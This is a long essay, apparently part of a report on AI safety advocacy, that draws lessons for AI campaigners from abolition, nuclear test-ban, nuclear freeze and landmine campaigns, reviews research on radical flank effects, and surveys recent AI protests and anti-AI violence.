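Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833. By then tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica, electoral reform had removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament, and more than a million people had signed petitions. Even so, the act immediately freed only children under six. Everyone else had to work as unpaid "apprentices" for their former owners for most of the week, for up to six years. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Abolitionists kept campaigning against apprenticeship, and the colonies ended it in 1838, two years early.

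The demand for immediate abolition therefore produced a gradual law that rewarded the wrongdoers. It was still far better than anything the gradualists had obtained in the previous decade. The government paid the owners only once, and apprenticeship had a final date, so neither concession let the planters block freedom permanently.

Historians dispute how much the campaign mattered. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the trade, and then slavery, as its sugar colonies lost their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament abolished it. Jones (1998), in *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838*, credits an increasingly hostile public, while other historians stress the revolts of enslaved people in Haiti and Jamaica. Slavery might have ended whatever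 the committee decided in 1787 if Williams was right, but the decision may have mattered a great deal if Drescher and Jones are, though nobody can know how Sharp's broader demand would have fared.

Miller is right that the British public changed its mind quickly. Many people had signed petitions against the slave trade within five years of the committee's first meeting. But emancipation took another four decades, and Transformer noted that this would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

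### Garrison, Douglass and the Constitution

Abolitionists in the United States argued about whether to take part in politics. William Lloyd Garrison, who founded the newspaper *The Liberator* in Boston in 1831, demanded immediate emancipation. By the 1840s he had decided that the Constitution was a bargain with slaveholders. It gave them extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, and included the clause on returning escaped slaves that Margalit uses to test his idea of a rotten compromise. Garrison refused to vote, opposed the new antislavery parties and wanted the free states to leave the Union. He burned a copy of the Constitution at a Fourth of July meeting in 1854.

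Garrison also argued for disunion from its consequences, although the position looks like a pure ethic of conviction. The federal government helped slaveholders recapture fugitives and put down revolts, and he reasoned that they would lose that help if the North left the Union.

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838 and began his public career as Garrison's ally. In 1851 he announced that he now thought the Constitution could be read as an antislavery document and that abolitionists should vote. He argued that leaving the Union might relieve Northerners of their share of the guilt but would abandon enslaved people to their masters. Garrison and his followers treated his change of mind as a betrayal, and his friendship with Garrison ended. In an 1855 lecture Douglass said, "I would unite with anybody to do right and with nobody to do wrong."

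By that rule he could support the Republican candidate for president in 1856, though the party promised only to keep slavery out of the western territories. Abraham Lincoln won the next election on much the same promise. Seven slave states left the Union before he took office, because they saw even this limit on slavery's growth as a threat to its survival. Slavery ended in 1865 after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Neither man had included war in his original strategy.

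That year Garrison proposed to dissolve the American Anti-Slavery Society because he thought it had achieved its purpose. Douglass objected that slavery would not be over until black men could vote. He had accepted partial measures for more than a decade, but this had not made him any more willing to settle for less at the end.

Many historians of the early twentieth century considered Garrison a fanatic who had hardened the South and helped to bring on the war. Aileen Kraditor defended him in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969), arguing that an agitator has a different job from a politician and that Garrison understood this. By insisting on the whole principle, he tried to change what the public would accept and left the bargaining to others. If she was right, Garrison and Douglass may have helped each other even while they quarrelled. Secession had so many causes, however,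 that nobody can isolate what Garrison contributed to it.

### The partial test ban

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world. In 1954 an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and SANE in the United States demanded an end to testing, and most of their members hoped disarmament would follow.

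The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over a complete ban on nuclear tests. They could not agree on inspections, which they needed because an underground test can look like a small earthquake. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963 they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the others' borders. President Kennedy won over his military chiefs, who were afraid of falling behind, by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests.

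The treaty greatly reduced fallout, even though France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. It did not slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The three governments also promised in the treaty to seek an end to all testing, but countries did not sign a complete ban until 1996, and thirty years later it had still not come into force.

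Meanwhile the movement shrank. In *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo*, a study of the freeze campaign, Santese (2014) describes the protests of the late 1970s as rising from the ashes of the 1963 treaty. One explanation is that fallout had frightened people who knew little about nuclear strategy, and the treaty removed it from their air and milk. But the movement might have declined without any treaty. The Cuban missile crisis was over, relations with Moscow had improved, and the Vietnam War soon took up many activists' time. Meyer, who studies social movements, also finds that antinuclear protest tends to come in waves.

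The test ban is the best historical evidence that a partial measure can satisfy the public and leave the main danger in place. That does not mean the campaigners should have refused it, since a complete ban was not available in 1963 and the partial one spared a great many people from radiation. If they made a mistake, it was having no further demand ready that would hold the public's interest once the fallout had gone.

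### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, gave American peace groups such a demand in 1979. They were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most of the public would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

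She had considered adding a demand that the superpowers stop intervening in other countries, but dropped it. She also rejected campaigns against single weapons. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), which recommends the freeze as a model for AI campaigners, says those campaigns involved technical arguments that most people avoided.

Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, describes events that helped Forsberg. NATO decided in December 1979 to put new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. Ronald Reagan then became president, planned a huge increase in military spending, and appointed officials who talked about surviving a nuclear war. Forsberg had wanted to spend several years winning over peace groups, interest groups and the wider public before turning to elections, but impatient supporters put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in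 November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, including some that Reagan carried.

The leaders of the nuclear freeze campaign tried to look respectable. They set up their headquarters in St Louis instead of on the East Coast and sought support from churches, unions and professional bodies. On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner estimates the crowd at nearly a million, while a caption in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* gives about 750,000. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls the next year found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against.

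In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway credited the freeze movement in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983), and wrote that no modern president had ever lost a vote on a major weapon before. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless the United States and the Soviet Union also cut their arsenals within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

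Reagan called that amendment "especially welcome" in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983). The magazine Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the final text neither endorsed his policy nor completely repudiated it. Twenty days after the vote, the House approved the MX money by 239 votes to 186, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983). Dozens of members had evidently voted for both a freeze and a new missile. The Senate defeated the freeze resolution, Reagan won re-election easily, and the movement faded as the media lost interest.

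Historians disagree about what the campaign against nuclear weapons achieved. Wittner thinks it pushed Reagan to reverse his position. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control stayed a hot issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, met Western peace campaigners often and said he had incorporated their demands into his "new thinking".

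Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, used White House files and reached a less favourable verdict. Officials treated the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and hardly discussed it as a policy. They tried to split its religious supporters from its secular ones by talking about abortion, described in one memo as a "public relations goldmine". Military spending kept rising. On the day of the great march, Reagan complained in his diary about a bad film and did not mention the march. Peterson thinks the plan for a missile shield in space, announced in March 1983, was partly a response to the freeze, which would mean the movement helped to start a weapons programme.

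Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, also thinks that historians have exaggerated the activists' influence. Freeman argues that the activists hastened Reagan's talks with Moscow and affected what the two sides discussed. Griffith replies that Reagan never wavered from his own proposal to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The United States stationed hundreds of those missiles in Europe, then traded them away in the treaty of December 1987. A freeze would have forbidden the deployment. If Griffith is right, a successful freeze campaign might have prevented the treaty that its admirers now credit it with achieving.

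These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because White House aides could think only about votes and still change what the president said in public. Wittner's evidence that officials feared the movement is convincing, but his case that the movement caused the treaties is weaker because it depends on Gorbachev, who had several reasons of his own to want to end the arms race.

The walkout's organisers claimed much more than Wittner. Irreplaceable told supporters that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The order of events does not support this. Reagan made his remark about unwinnable war eight weeks before the march. In the year after the march, he called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced the missile shield. In November 1983 the first of the new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked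 out of the talks on them. The treaty came four years later. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) dates the end of the build-up to Gorbachev's time. The organisers could fairly say that the freeze campaign made careless talk of nuclear war politically damaging for a president and may have hastened negotiations that a new Soviet leader made possible.

Politics Outdoors (2026), a blog on protest, observes that movements get no credit unless their organisers claim it. That gives organisers a good reason to retell the story of the nuclear freeze, but also a motive to embellish it. Critics simplify the story too. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Whether or not the freeze was good strategy, it frightened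 an administration that had at first ignored it.

### A landmine treaty without the United States

Landmine campaigners won a binding treaty by leaving some of the most powerful countries out of it. Governments had tried to regulate mines in talks that included China, Russia and India. Because the talks worked by consensus, reluctant countries could weaken the rules, and in 1996 the talks produced a set of technical limits. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to come back and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

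The United States joined the negotiations only at the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, with a package of five demands. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, they included an exception for Korea, another for American systems that mix anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, an optional nine-year delay and a right to opt out. The Pentagon made a serious argument that its "smart" mines, which disarm themselves, rarely hurt civilians and could slow an invasion of South Korea.

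*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) explains why the other countries refused. Delegates thought that a text weak enough for Washington still wouldn't attract Moscow or Beijing, so they would lose the clear ban and gain only one signature. African states, some of which had more mines in the ground than almost anywhere else, wanted a ban with no exceptions. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to block any concession under the two-thirds voting rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* also reported the objection that an exception for smart mines would be unfair, because it would let a rich country keep its expensive weapons while poor countries gave up their cheap ones.

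The United States withdrew its proposals when it saw it would lose, and 89 countries adopted the landmine treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*.

The campaign held firm on what the treaty would forbid but gave way on timing and inspection. Countries got four years to destroy their stockpiles, a compromise between the three years in an earlier proposal and the much longer periods that Chile, Spain and Finland wanted. They got ten years to clear their minefields and could apply for more time. They could keep some mines for training, and campaigners failed to get a limit on the number. Mexico and Germany disagreed over how to check compliance, and the resulting rules were loose enough that one senior source told Velin they set a bad precedent.

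By 2022, 164 countries had joined the landmine treaty, and it also influenced some countries that stayed outside it. In 2014 the United States adopted the treaty's rules everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy*. But American policy changed from one president to the next, and Russia, which never joined, laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders.

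Admirers of the mine ban treaty say it made mines shameful even for countries that had not signed. Sceptics say governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed. InDepthNews' *The US Declares an Exception to Its New Policy* reported that Human Rights Watch had cited retired American commanders who thought mines had little or no military value in Korea, which unintentionally supported the sceptics' argument. The 2025 withdrawals from the treaty suggest that the shame lasted only while the countries that left felt safe.

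### Conditions that made a difference

The five episodes suggest what to look for when deciding whether accepting a partial gain or firmly refusing it will work, but they do not show that either conviction or responsibility works better in general.

| Campaign | First gain | What followed | What holdouts could do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British slavery** | Parliament ends the slave trade, 1807 | Emancipation act, 1833 | Other countries kept slaves, but could not restore slavery in British colonies | 46 years from the first committee |
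| **American slavery** | Lincoln wins on a promise to stop slavery spreading, 1860 | Secession, war and abolition, 1865 | Slave states left the Union and fought | 34 years from *The Liberator* |
| **Nuclear testing** | Partial ban, 1963 | Complete ban signed in 1996, not in force by 2026 | France and China kept testing above ground | 33 years between the two treaties |
| **Nuclear freeze** | Non-binding House resolution, 1983 | No freeze, but a missile treaty in 1987 | Either superpower could prevent a freeze | 7 years from Forsberg's call |
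| **Landmines** | Treaty with no exceptions for use, 1997 | 164 members by 2022, then five notices of withdrawal | Countries outside could lay mines and frighten their neighbours into leaving | 14 months from Axworthy's invitation |

Partial gains led to more when they weakened the other side. The act of 1806 put some slave traders out of business, so fewer people fought the act of 1807. The test ban instead strengthened the other side, because it removed the fallout that had brought in supporters, and Kennedy's promise gave weapons laboratories more work. An advocate estimating how a weak AI law would affect the chances of a strong one could therefore ask which side it would strengthen. Compulsory audits create a profession with an interest in keeping them. A law that prevented embarrassing public accidents while development continued out of sight might calm voters without making them much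 safer.

How much a holdout matters depends on the danger. Britain could free the people in its own colonies whatever France or the United States did. Mozambique became safer as it cleared its own mines, even while the United States kept mines in storage. A nuclear freeze needed both superpowers, because neither would stop while the other continued. A halt to superintelligence resembles the freeze. If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty that left out the United States or China would fail at its main purpose. Campaigners could more sensibly copy the landmine treaty for measures that help each country separately, such as rules on testing and reporting, or to build support before the main powers agree.

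The time available affects both strategies. The British abolitionists could fail for twenty years and still win, although people died on slave ships in the meantime. Their patience would make no sense to someone who expects superintelligence in 2029. Diplomats finished the landmine treaty in little more than a year, partly by not waiting for the countries that a ban on superintelligence would need most.

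### The limits of historical analogy

Five cases are too few to measure how often a strategy works, and they differ in almost everything else. Slavery was a visible and enormous wrong, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and landmines injured people every day. Many of the harms that AI safety advocates fear have not happened, so opponents can deny that these harms ever will.

People also remember campaigns that succeeded, or that they can describe as successes. In 1945 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began campaigning to warn the public about its dangers. They knew more about the subject than anyone else and had politicians' attention, much like AI researchers in 2026. Meyer writes that broad public concern lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. Someone who wanted to discourage AI campaigners could choose this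 case as easily as Irreplaceable chose the freeze.

Nobody can say precisely how much a campaign contributed, even in a well-documented case. A participant in an online discussion, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of the influence on Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'", and 5 to 15 per cent of the influence on the treaties that followed. Such figures make an opinion clear enough to argue with, but the first rests on a mistaken account of events. Reagan never moved towards a freeze, since he wanted to build new missiles and then negotiate reductions.

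The largest difference is the deadline. Abolitionists and antinuclear campaigners believed that every year of delay was terrible or dangerous, but they could try again after a defeat. The partial test ban disappointed many of its supporters, but their successors could still organise the freeze sixteen years later. Many AI safety advocates expect a point after which nobody will be able to correct a mistake, and think it may come within a few years. None of the five campaigns worked under that condition, so an advocate cannot learn from their history how long she can safely wait for a second law.

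## Whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones

Kraditor's defence of Garrison describes a division of labour that many activists still believe in. Radicals ask for more than anyone will grant, which widens the range of demands politicians can discuss, and moderates then win concessions. If movements work this way, PauseAI's demand for a halt makes an audit law easier to pass, and people who lobby for audits should welcome the demand. Many moderates expect the opposite. Anton Leicht feared that officials would associate AI safety experts with protesters and stop listening to the experts.

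Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones, which can be good or bad, the radical flank effect. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, explains that a group counts as radical or moderate according to how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, language and tactics, so the label can change over time. White Americans once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as radical, but by the 1960s it was a mainstream civil rights organisation.

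### How the effect could work

A radical group may help a moderate one by making it more appealing in comparison. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may think better of activists who collect signatures.

Disruption also draws attention to an issue, which moderates can use. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation, and most people disliked its methods. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, still credits the group with greatly raising the profile of insulation. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed, but more moderate groups working on insulation then won changes in policy.

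Radicals may also give their opponents a reason to deal with moderates. An AI company that fears a ban might agree to a reasonable law requiring audits, hoping it would weaken support for the ban. This gives moderates bargaining power, though the company has less reason to make a deal if it expects the campaign for a ban to continue anyway.

Radical groups harm moderate ones mostly because outsiders do not distinguish between groups as carefully as the groups do. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, once disrupted trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class area, and videos showed people dragging activists off the trains. A 2022 article in Waging Nonviolence defends some radical tactics but says this incident may have hurt the whole British climate movement. A government can also respond to a few disruptive activists with laws that restrict everyone's right to protest.

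The size of the radical group may decide which effect is stronger. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on radical flanks, argues that a weak radical flank makes a movement's centre look moderate and easier to deal with, while a strong one damages the movement's credibility and provokes a backlash. By that reasoning, the radical AI groups are currently too small to do the moderates much harm.

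### Donations and votes in the 1960s

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), Haines tested whether radicals helped or harmed moderates by tracing the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He reasoned that if radicals were discrediting the movement, outsiders would give less to its moderates. Instead, the moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards. After 1965, the income of SNCC and another radical group, the Congress of Racial Equality, fell. Haines also argued that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 granted long-standing moderate demands because officials feared something worse.

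Haines's income data are poor. Morgan (1990) pointed out in a review, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, that Haines had estimated or could not find 46 per cent of the figures. Haines also gave the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers an important part in his argument but had no income figures for either. Donors may also have given for reasons unrelated to radicals, such as seeing television footage of police attacking peaceful marchers.

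The political scientist Omar Wasow studied votes instead, and his results were less encouraging. He compared similar counties in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, counting a county as exposed if a Black-led protest took place within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were about 90 per cent white, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Exposure to protests where the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

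Violence might have broken out in places already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate its effect. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, but rain kept people indoors in others. Rain that week should have had no other effect on an election seven months later. Wasow estimated that nearby violence reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in heavily white counties. Rain in the days before the murder, or later in April when few protests took place, had no detectable relation to the vote. Using a more cautious estimate of about 2 points, he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

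Haines and Wasow could both be right, because donors and swing voters are different people. A riot could lead a sympathetic donor to give money to the NAACP and an undecided voter in Ohio to vote for Nixon. The laws that Haines cited also passed before most of the violence that Wasow studied. Moderates may therefore gain money and members from a radical flank and still lose the government that would have granted their demands.

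### Radical tactics and radical demands

Groups with radical tactics often have radical demands too, so historical cases seldom show which of the two affects moderate groups. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated the effects of tactics and demands in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 participants in total.

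Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's demand and tactics but kept the second, a moderate group, the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

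Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate one from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Participants in the climate experiment also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. The contrast between the groups seems to explain this, since participants who had read about the stone-throwing rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more.

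Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. The table gives the average support in each condition.

| First group's demand and tactics | Support for the moderate group: animal rights | Support for the moderate group: climate |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate demand, moderate tactics** | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| **Moderate demand, radical tactics** | 5.32 | 73.5 |
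| **Radical demand, moderate tactics** | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| **Radical demand, radical tactics** | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements as a guide to what a group is like.

Participants supported the first group much less when it was radical. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut its support from 3.94 to 2.99, and a radical demand cut it from 4.46 to 2.53. But neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, such as eating less meat or passing climate policies.

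These experiments probably favoured a positive result, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were the same. Every participant also read about another group before the moderate one, so the results compare the effect of a radical group with that of a second moderate group. They cannot show how the moderates would have done alone.

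Later experiments had partly similar results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented news articles about protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The British articles covered protests over a university's catering, and the American ones covered protests over fracking. In the British experiment, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American one, the clear effect was a loss of support for the radicals themselves.

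Researchers disagree more about the effect on the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Climate protests may have a different effect. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than moderate protests did. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had found less support for the extreme group. The most consistent finding in this research is that radical groups lose support for themselves.

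### Just Stop Oil

Researchers studied the effect outside an experiment when members of the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The group wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest. They linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, within two weeks.

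This is better evidence than a response to an invented article, because people saw the protest in the ordinary news, along with what its opponents said about it. But it is less able to show cause, since following climate news closely that month might have led people both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The effect is also small. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

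Berglund and colleagues studied the group's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025. The group received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of it, but only 7 per cent could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Most coverage was about the disruption. In a sample of articles from April 2022, the great majority quoted activists. By June 2023 only about half as many did, and more quoted angry members of the public. Only 16 per cent of the public had a favourable view of the group.

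Even so, the campaign may have influenced what politicians argued about. The number of articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of the protests. Ministers then used the group against their opponents, and the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", an association of the kind moderates fear. Opinion shifted in favour of new licences that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and had shifted back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues found no discernible effect of the protests on opinion about climate change or the licences. They think the government's arguments caused the shift, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted.

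In July 2024 a court sentenced five of the protesters to between four and five years in prison. In the researchers' 2023 survey, only 29 per cent of people supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general. A year later, in a poll specifically about Just Stop Oil's activists, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences.

### AI protest so far

AI protesters have done much less than this. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that he had been to a brief PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. Hunger strikers in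 other movements usually press governments to act, but these strikers targeted AI companies. A hunger strike shows extreme commitment while threatening nobody else, so experiments with stone-throwing are weak evidence of its effect.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

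The protests grew somewhat in 2026. PauseAI held its largest protest yet in London that February, with around 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Jacob Coxon's post drew enormous public attention, but only about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in the city on 17 September, eight days after Coxon's resignation (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Activists held a nationwide "Freeze AI" protest the following month (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*).

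Some opposition to AI became violent. On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that officers had found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its executives. In June the police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped with the firebombing, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. By October, McCabe (2026) had examined the record of anti-AI violence for the think tank CSIS in *Will AI Concerns Become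 a New Source of Terrorism?*

The firebombing's effect on opinion is hard to isolate, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation followed within five months and pushed opinion the other way. The firebombing did not stop legislation. Illinois lawmakers passed compulsory audits within two months of it, and the bills in Congress were stronger in December than in June. Wasow's results still give advocates a strong reason to worry about any further violence, because the voters he studied punished politicians who had neither taken part in violence nor encouraged it.

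### A radical demand pursued lawfully

PauseAI differs from the usual radical flank. A pause is a radical demand by the standards of Congress, but PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and ControlAI lobbies legislators in the ordinary way. Both are closest to the third row of the table, where a group with a radical demand uses peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but making a radical demand had no significant effect overall. If the same is true of AI, campaigners for a pause have little effect on public support for moderates. Stop AI, which blocks office doors, is closer to the groups with radical tactics. The animal rights group in the experiment also blocked doors, but it went much further, covering streets in blood and sometimes advocating violence.

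Ordinary people may not consider a pause radical. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause was broadly popular with Americans. The demands that Simpson and colleagues tested, such as an end to all human use of animals, were far less popular. If voters already think a pause is reasonable, demanding one cannot make an audit law look moderate by contrast.

A radical demand might affect legislators even if it does not affect the public, because legislators vote on demands and know a good deal about each bill. Leicht's warning that politicians would condemn a pause to make their own proposals look friendly to growth also describes contrast well. A senator who can say that she opposes Sanders's data centre moratorium may find it easier to vote for audits. Brendan Steinhauser used the superintelligence ban similarly in September, when he praised its sponsors' concern but declined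 to support the bill. Simpson and colleagues expect the contrast to be stronger when moderates explicitly distance themselves from radicals.

The legislative record does not show how much this mattered. The strongest federal bills appeared within three months of the Sanders–Casar bill, but the summer's incidents and the midterm elections explain them at least as well. Illinois passed its audit law three months before Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, so moderates do not always need a proposed ban alongside their own bill.

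Opponents can also undo the contrast between moderates and radicals by treating everyone who worries about AI as one group. Foundation for Freedom Online attacked METR, which does not organise protests, and Shapps did much the same to Labour. Moderates can protect themselves a little by openly stating their disagreements with radicals. An advocate who publicly condemns a blockade while privately hoping to benefit from it would be deceiving people, and her opponents could use that against her if they found out.

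This evidence gives campaigners little reason to demand a halt mainly to help moderates, because the measured benefits are small and come from tactics that most AI groups reject. Campaigners who demand a halt because they think nothing less would work have a reason that doesn't depend on the flank effect. But those who would settle for audits, and demand a halt only to make audits look moderate, are relying on an effect that the experiments did not find.

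## Whether plain talk of extinction wins or loses support

Campaigners who want a halt for its own sake have to win support for it, and advocates disagree about how. Nate Soares thinks people respond well to a plain statement that AI could kill everyone. Others think this puts people off, and would rather talk about jobs or children and ask for modest rules. The disagreement could be tested by comparing how many people act when a campaigner says "this could kill everyone, so stop" with how many act when she talks about nearer harms and asks for less.

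Her sentence combines a warning with a demand, and a full test would vary the two separately. Researchers would tell some people about extinction and others about job losses, then ask half of each group to back a halt and half to back an audit law. They would count how many people signed a petition or wrote to a representative. So far researchers have mostly tested the warning alone. The results may also differ between the public, legislators and technical experts.

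### What warnings do to beliefs

Critics have long objected that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

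People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

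This is a fairly good answer to the critics, but it is less useful to campaigners, because the effects are small and someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe without doing anything about it.

### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public, and give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer care.

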